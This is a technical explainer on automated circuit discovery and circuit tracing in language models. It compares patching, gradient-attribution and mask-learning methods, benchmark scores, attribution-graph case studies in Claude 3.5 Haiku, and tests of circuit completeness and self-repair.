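In principle, a computer could find the best circuit by testing every possible subgraph. Each edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so a graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subgraphs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, more than the 11,600 given earlier because it treats each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. A graph with 32,491 edges has about 10^9,781 subgraphs. Practical methods test far fewer and differ mainly in how they decide which edges to keep.

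### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. The researcher supplies clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. For each edge, ACDC does the following:

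1. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. If the divergence rose by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

One task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. For this task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

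ACDC's result can depend on the order of its tests. If a model has two routes that can each produce the parity verdict alone, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still produces the verdict. It then keeps the second route because the verdict now depends on it. Conmy and colleagues found that the order mattered in one of their experiments. The choice of corrupted values also mattered. On two tiny models built from known programs, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

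ACDC is also slow on large models. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has 3.88 million edges to test, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024).

### Estimating effects from a gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference m would change if each activation changed slightly. A single backward pass through the model computes the gradient for all activations. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is:

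effect on m ≈ (u_corrupted − u_clean) · ∂m/∂v

Here u_corrupted and u_clean are the outputs of u on the two prompts, and ∂m/∂v is the gradient at the input of v in the clean run. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) computed this estimate for each edge, ranked the edges by its absolute size and kept the top k. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, however many edges there are.

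The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one. Imagine that a head in the parity task outputs a single number a, which signals that the total is odd, and that a later layer turns it into support for "no" but has a ceiling:

m = 4 × min(a, 1)

In the clean run a is 3, so m is 4. In the corrupted run a is 0. Patching the head lowers m from 4 to 0, so the true effect is −4. But at a = 3 the ceiling makes the curve flat, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. Attribution patching therefore misses a head that controls the whole preference. In the other direction, from a = 0 to a = 3, the gradient at the starting point is 4 and the estimate is (3 − 0) × 4 = 12, three times the true effect.

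Syed and colleagues found the second kind of error in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Attribution patching's estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact patching effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. Even so, attribution patching matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They suggest using it to discard most edges with little compute, then running ACDC on the rest. This combination worked better than attribution patching alone.

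### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues address the flat-gradient problem with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It runs the model on several blends of the corrupted and clean prompts' embeddings, and replaces the single gradient with an average:

effect on m ≈ (u_corrupted − u_clean) · (1/s) × (sum of ∂m/∂v over s blends)

Suppose a rises evenly from 0 to 3 as the blend moves from corrupted to clean. With five steps, the gradients at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 are 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.8. The estimate is now −3 × 0.8 = −2.4 instead of 0, but still short of −4. With more steps it approaches −4, because the gradient is 4 along a third of the path. Hanna and colleagues use five steps in practice.

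The difference was large on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, and many of their heads had no incoming edges and so received only corrupted input. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. But on the Mary-and-John task, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while exact patching soon passed 0.8.

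EAP-IG's estimates correlated better with the exact effects and identified the few dozen most important edges more accurately, which may be enough for building a small circuit. Surprisingly, the estimates were not consistently closer to the exact effects.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear processing after the patched component rather than in the component itself. They calculate a correction from how quickly the gradient changes in the direction of the patch, and flag an estimate as unreliable when the correction is large relative to the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the flagged components. In the largest models Zhang and Wang tested, splitting the correction into five steps cut the error by up to 82%. The steps matter in cases like the example above, where the curve is flat around a = 3 and a correction calculated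 only at that point would still be 0.

### Learning what to keep

Attribution patching scores each edge as if all the others stayed intact. If two routes can each compensate for the loss of the other, both could score near zero and be left out of the circuit. Learning a mask instead adjusts the selection of all edges together.

In Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, every edge has a number z between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets this mixture:

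z × (current value) + (1 − z) × (corrupted value)

Training changes only the mask, not the model's own parameters. It lowers the KL divergence between the masked model's output and the full model's while pushing the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a cutoff turns each z into 0 or 1. On a version of the Mary-and-John task with varied sentences, the resulting circuits had 2.65 times fewer edges than equally faithful ones from the next-best method. Training on the whole selection still doesn't guarantee that a circuit includes backups. The pressure to remove edges favours dropping one of the two parity routes, because keeping both doesn't improve the output.

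Edge Pruning needs a new training run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains for all sizes at once. Every component has a score S, and each training step picks a random budget k, the number of components to keep. The mask for a component is σ(S + c), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the algorithm chooses c so that the masks add up to k. For instance, with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of 2. The step then runs the partly patched model and adjusts the scores to favour the clean prompt's answer.

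A larger budget raises every mask without changing their order, so training produces a single ranking of the components. The top 10 components always contain the top 5, which is why the method is named after nested dolls.

### Why position matters

Most automatic methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, then include the edge at all positions or at none. But a head that copies "odd" to the verdict may do something unrelated while the model is writing the first partial sum.

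In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two errors caused by adding up an edge's scores across positions. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another adds up to 0 and looks irrelevant. An edge that scores 2 at a single position ranks below one that scores 1.5 at two positions, even though the first edge's largest score is higher. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, they compared rankings that allow positive and negative scores to cancel with rankings that don't. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they applied one ranking method to different samples of the data.

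One version of attribution patching scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections that attention makes between positions, by corrupting one query, key or value at a time and recalculating the head's output. On the task of completing a range of years, its circuits were about as faithful as the usual kind but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

This is simple only when the same position means the same thing in every prompt. In a model that splits numbers into digits, a partial sum of 8 in the parity task is one token and 11 is two, so every later token shifts by one position. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. For example, "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both fill the span "subject". The method adds up the scores within each span, averages them over the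 prompts, finds a circuit between spans, and maps it back onto the tokens of each prompt.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the schemas. These worked better when Claude also received a list of the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. With this list, Claude separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-made schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas. The method can't combine prompts whose spans come in different orders.

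### Comparing the methods

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare search methods on the same models and prompts. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are the Mary-and-John task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about a colour stated in the prompt, and school science questions. For each task, the benchmark includes only the models that do reasonably well on it.

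Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the edges, the two scores are:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve from k = 0 to k = 1, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1 over the same range, and lower is better. Outperforming the model rather than matching it therefore improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD. For example, if a method's circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.5, its CPR would be 1.5, compared with 1 for a perfect copy of the model. Its CMD would be 0.5, the same as if the circuits all had a faithfulness of 0.5.

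Neither score is ideal. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the answer, since including them lowers faithfulness. Arora and colleagues point out that in CPR, overshooting at one circuit size can hide a shortfall at another. Half of the area also comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges. Less than 1% of it comes from circuits with up to 1% of the edges, which are the only ones a person could hope to interpret.

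In the original tests, EAP-IG did best on average. Patching each edge exactly did not always give the best results. Its CMD on the Mary-and-John task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it was slow, and they also note that the effects of patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a research competition, used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight methods that three teams entered. One team averaged the scores of three attribution methods and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team discarded edges whose effects changed sign between samples of the data, fixed the share of helpful edges, and used integer programming to choose the circuit. The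 third team scored entire paths from input to output. The table gives results on the Mary-and-John task.

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Averaged scores | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Stable edges and integer programming | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
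| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

The averaged scores gave the best CPR. The stable edges generally did well on CMD, although there was little room to improve CMD on this task. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, the stable edges did badly, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

A method's CPR and CMD often can't come from the same circuits. For example, circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 are on average at least 1.43 away from 1, so their CMD can't be 0.03. The mismatch probably arises because the same edge scores can be ranked in two ways. Ranking by signed score selects the helpful edges, while ranking by absolute value also includes harmful ones.

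Matryoshka Attribution has since raised the average CPR on the benchmark's private test set to 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This is strong evidence that it finds components that favour the right answer. But a faithfulness averaging 5.6 means that the circuits favour that answer far more strongly than the model does, so they poorly describe how the model balances support for and against it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP, which changes how gradients pass through the model's nonlinear parts, had a better CMD than the original methods on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and came second on the other two. JuntaLearner, a newer method from Vaidyanathan and colleagues that patches sets of heads together, had a better CMD than Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits on the public test set.

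### What the search returns

All these methods return a subgraph, usually with a score for each part. The scores don't determine how many parts to keep, so the researcher still has to choose a size or threshold. Even a very sparse circuit can be large. Bhaskar and colleagues matched CodeLlama-13B's performance on logical expressions such as "True and not False" with about 0.04% of its edges, or roughly 1,500.

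The search also doesn't identify what each component computes. Conmy and colleagues automated only the patching step, so researchers must still propose and test a function for each one.

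## How does circuit tracing follow a decision through features?

Most search methods return attention heads and MLP layers, but one head or layer can do many unrelated jobs. In the parity task, a single MLP layer might compute the total's last digit, the total's approximate size and whether a new line comes next. A graph with one node for the whole layer can't show which of these results affected the answer. Circuit tracing breaks the computation into features and follows their influence on one another from the prompt to the answer.

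### From MLP layers to features

Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) links this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. Features found by a sparse dictionary are easier to interpret than neurons, but they are hard to follow through an MLP layer because each one typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*).

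A transcoder gets around this by imitating the whole layer. It takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

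ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to 0. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to bring ŷ_ℓ close to the real MLP output at every layer, with a penalty for having many active features.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion.

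### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP layer and keeps the original attention heads. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence.

Small errors in early layers grow in later ones, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add back the exact difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors the model uses to rescale the stream, at their values from the original run. This local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly on that prompt. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence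 that the two models work the same way.

Freezing these parts makes the input to each feature a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error corrections and the likely next tokens. For two features s and t, the edge is:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (linear weight from s to t)

The weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. Some routes stay in the residual stream at one position, and others go through attention heads, which scale them by the frozen attention patterns.

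As an invented example, suppose a feature for "odd" is active after Qwen3-4B has written the total, 19. A feature for numbers ending in 9 has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to the "odd" feature, so the edge between them is 3. A feature for questions about parity contributes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total input to the "odd" feature is 3.2. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 3.2, and most of that comes from the last digit in the graph.

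Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge weight and rescales the weights into each node so that they add up to 1. To calculate a node's total influence on the output, it multiplies these rescaled weights along each path from the node to the output, then adds up the results. By default it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, usually a tenth of the original number, and then prunes their edges.

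Researchers then group features with similar roles by hand. When the model abbreviates the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. Grouping takes some judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that worked well enough. They also found that features can be narrower than their labels suggest. On twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active every time.

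Finally, because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation, since setting it to 0 may barely affect the output. If feature A activates B and B activates C in the graph, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, because the experiment uses the same frozen weights as the graph. The researchers therefore learn more from whether C and the answer also change.

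### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

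In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Both routes lead to features that raise the score of "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs the two steps and also uses a shortcut.

Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model output completions that weren't capitals.

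The strongest test targeted the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the model's "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some places outside the US states required stronger activation. So the model's representation of the state can determine the answer, but the swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut contributes without intervention.

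A graph for the sum 36 + 59 is closer to the parity task. Haiku computed the last digit and the approximate size of the total along separate routes, then combined them to get 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, but the last digit was 8, as if the model had added 9 to itself. However, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given 92. If Qwen3-4B has a similar last-digit route, it could decide whether a total is even without computing the whole number.

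### Whether to answer at all

A second example from Lindsey and colleagues is the choice between answering and declining. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answers "Basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises and replies that it can't find a record of this person. Without the chat format, the model guesses that Batkin plays pickleball.

The graph for Batkin contains a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also strengthen the group. In the graph for Jordan, features for known people and answerable questions suppress the "can't answer" group, which lets the basketball features determine the response.

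Activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing these features in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the team had found only part of the mechanism.

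The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A familiar name therefore seems to push the model towards answering, even when it lacks the requested fact.

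### What the graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one position to another, but not why a head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but left out the step in which the model picked out 1945. They investigated manually and found three features that are active on correct options and play a crucial role. In the parity task, a graph might likewise trace "no" to the written word "odd" without explaining why a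 head attended to it.

The standard graph also shows only active features, but a decision may depend on a feature that stays off. Haiku's answer to the question about Jordan depends on "can't answer" being suppressed. Lindsey and colleagues found this by comparing prompts with known and unknown names and adding the relevant inactive features to the graph. Without this comparison, they would have had to choose from tens of millions of inactive features.

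Error nodes are another gap, because they influence later features but have no inputs and no interpretation. Any path traced back to one ends there. When a user asked Haiku for malicious code, using scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Ameisen and colleagues could see the features behind the model's refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

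Even a graph without errors might describe the wrong mechanism, because the transcoder is trained to match the MLPs' outputs and could compute them differently. A cross-layer feature can stand in for a signal that the original model strengthens layer by layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph from separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph was much easier to follow but omitted this interaction.

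Ameisen and colleagues checked how well the graphs predict the original model's behaviour. On 20 prompts, a feature's influence on later features in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it from the model. When they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

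### Measuring how much the features explain

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph comes from features instead of errors. The graph completeness score averages the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that comes through paths that start at the prompt's tokens and contain no error nodes.

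Suppose a graph is a single chain from a token through two features to the answer, and at each of the three steps 90% of the input comes from the chain and 10% from an error node. The graph completeness score is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, because the error at each step reduces the share of the answer's input that traces back to the token.

In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues reported average scores for 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Their transcoder activates exactly 360 features per token but can distribute them unevenly across layers, so layers that are hard to imitate get more.

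| Transcoder | Active features per token | Replacement score | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible number per layer | 360 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Ten features in every layer | 360 | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| JumpReLU, as in the original method | 452 | 0.589 | 0.897 |

About 90% of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens, but only about 62% of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt. The best transcoder leaves 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The scores also come only from prompts where the model's prediction was correct, so they give little evidence of how well the graphs explain mistakes.

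Pruning lowers the scores further, because the removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues got a graph completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough to understand may therefore leave out much of the influence that the full graph explains.

A high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because that requires comparing the circuit with the model after removing the same parts from both. Frozen attention doesn't count as an error, so the World War II graph could score well while omitting how the model chose an option. A transcoder can also produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the model's without lowering the scores.

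### Explaining where attention goes

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed the missing attention step by explaining attention patterns through pairs of features and adding the results to attribution graphs. As in the harm-pressure study by Goel and colleagues, a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = sum over i and j of (activation of i) × (activation of j) × (weight for the pair)

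Feature i is active at the position where the head is working, and feature j at the position it might attend to.

The number of feature pairs makes this difficult, since with 235 active features at each position, one head could have about 55,000 pairs for a single attention score. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that studying one head at a time could mislead, because the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a few interpretable subspaces in which matching queries and keys produce high attention.

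ACC++, which Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, needs neither a transcoder nor a corrupted prompt. It improves on a method from Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Both use the singular value decomposition of a head's query-key matrix, which splits the attention score into separate channels:

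score = σ₁(x_d·u₁)(v₁·x_s) + σ₂(x_d·u₂)(v₂·x_s) + …

Here x_d is the state at the position where the head is working and x_s the state at the position it attends to. Each channel k has a strength σ_k and two directions, u_k and v_k. To explain why a head attended to a particular token, ACC++ does the following:

1. Split each of the two states into the outputs of all the earlier components that contributed to it.
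2. Measure what each component contributed along each channel. Each combination of a component and a channel is a candidate signal.
3. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to that token, taking into account that all the tokens compete for attention.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold, and keep the removed signals as the explanation.

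The procedure starts with the attention heads that directly affect the answer, traces their signals back to the earlier heads that sent them, and repeats the process for those heads. It uses the activations from a single forward pass. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the resulting graphs had an average of 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for the earlier method.

These graphs showed that a name mover head can use different signals depending on whether the correct name appears first or second, which a list of heads would not show. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover head matches this signal and copies "Kelly". When the correct answer is the name that appears first, that signal can't identify it, and the same head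 relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

A language model wrote the descriptions, and an automated check tested whether they fit the contexts that produced each signal better than they fit random contexts. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

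If an MLP layer sent the signal, ACC++ also identifies that layer but doesn't trace what caused its output. Attribution graphs do trace the computation through MLPs, but they take attention as given. In the parity task, ACC++ might find the signal that makes a head attend to the total, while an attribution graph might explain how an MLP there computed that 19 is odd.

### Tracing what a probe detects

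An attribution graph normally starts from the model's next token, so it can't explain information that the model represents but doesn't express. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give the example of a report that quotes a toxic message, which the model continues with the word "removed". Their method, concept-targeted attribution, starts the graph from a probe's score instead:

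S = θ · x

Here θ is the direction a linear probe learned for a concept such as toxicity, and x is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. The rest of the construction stays the same, so the graph shows which features made the concept detectable.

Palit and colleagues built a graph for the probe's score and another for the next token, then removed features that appeared in only one graph or in both. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B.

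| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The researchers conclude that representing a concept and producing a token rely on separable circuits. The separation is clear for toxicity, although removing the shared features lowered the probe's score slightly more than removing the features specific to the probe. For truthfulness, the probe's score depended mostly on the shared features, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-specific features had almost no effect on it. Some separation is also expected because the researchers chose each set of features for its influence on one target and not the other.

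The graphs are perhaps more useful for checking what a probe has learned. One of the most informative features for the truthfulness probe responded to place names, probably because many of the test statements are false claims about geography, such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". Another responded to factual claims in the style of news reports. For sentiment, the most informative feature was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to detect the type of text rather than the opinion.

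On the parity prompt, concept-targeted attribution could show whether a probe detects "no" from the last digit of the total or from the word "odd". It would still be subject to the transcoder's errors and would still treat attention patterns as fixed. It also explains only the probe's score, so a researcher would have to remove the features it identifies and check whether Qwen3-4B's verdict changes.

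## How can one tell whether a circuit is complete?

A faithful circuit can be incomplete, as the example of two routes to the parity verdict showed. Whether a search finds the second route depends on the direction of patching and on what the other components do during patching.

### Gates with two inputs

Suppose components A₁ and A₂ each output 1 when they detect an odd total and 0 otherwise. A later component B takes these outputs as its inputs and supports "no" when its value is 1. Both inputs are 1 in the clean run, where the total is odd, and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows B's value if B is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when either input is 1, and if B is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both are.

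| Run | A₁, A₂ | B as an OR gate | B as an AND gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A₁ noised | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A₁ denoised | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Heimersheim and Nanda's two small circuits, noising detects the inputs of the AND gate but not those of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

Chen and colleagues add a third type, the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes separately to a sum. Noising and denoising both detect its inputs. Noising therefore recovers whole AND and ADDER gates, and denoising recovers whole OR and ADDER gates.

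Among search methods that use noising, attribution patching misses both inputs of an OR gate, while ACDC and Edge Pruning tend to keep one. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit contains every edge into AND and ADDER gates but only one edge into each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every edge into OR and ADDER gates but only one into each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues therefore run each search with both noising and denoising, and keep the same number of edges in each case. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. If the noising circuit were much larger, some of its extra ADDER edges would be mislabeled as AND.

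The gate labels were checked on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small by removing gate inputs. Removing one input of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two. Removing one input of an OR gate did little damage, and removing two inputs of an ADDER gate did much more than removing one. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

On three tasks, removing the combined circuits disrupted the model more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. For Edge Pruning circuits with 1,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, pairs of noising-only circuits differed by about 90 more edges on average than pairs of combined circuits. Faithfulness hardly changed, which Chen and colleagues concede makes it hard to show that their circuits are better. However, a faithfulness test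 was unlikely to show an improvement because it can't detect the missing half of an OR gate.

### Backups and self-repair

The gates assume that both inputs are active from the start, but some backups, like the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues attributed to dropout, are nearly inactive until another component fails. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it.

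Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways while the model completed facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely token. The total effect is how much that score falls when the researchers replace the layer's output with values from other prompts and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

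In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute more. Some later MLP layers had been lowering the score of the most likely token, and after the ablation they lowered it less. Both changes made layer 18 look less important than it was.

Other causes of self-repair are less specific. Transformers rescale the residual stream before using it, so removing a component changes the scaling factor and therefore the weight of everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) identified this as one source of self-repair.

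Layers may also correct each other in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The correction grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution, so removing a layer probably also removes some of the correction. This pattern can't explain the backups in the Mary-and-John circuit, because that circuit is in GPT-2, which doesn't show the pattern.

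### The interaction inside a patching score

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (June 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions that make noising and denoising disagree. A component's noising effect includes its interaction with the rest of the model:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = m(clean) − m(clean with A corrupted) − m(corrupted with A clean) + m(corrupted)

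With the values of B from the table, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate. A negative interaction means the component matters less when everything else has its clean value, often because something else can produce the same effect. A positive interaction means the component needs other components to have its effect.

In GPT-2 small, one name mover head had a denoising effect of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28, which left a noising effect of only 0.29. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads had denoising effects close to zero, and nearly all their importance came from positive interactions.

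The denoising and noising rankings misplaced different heads. Four of the backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th of the 144 heads under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one of them did under denoising.

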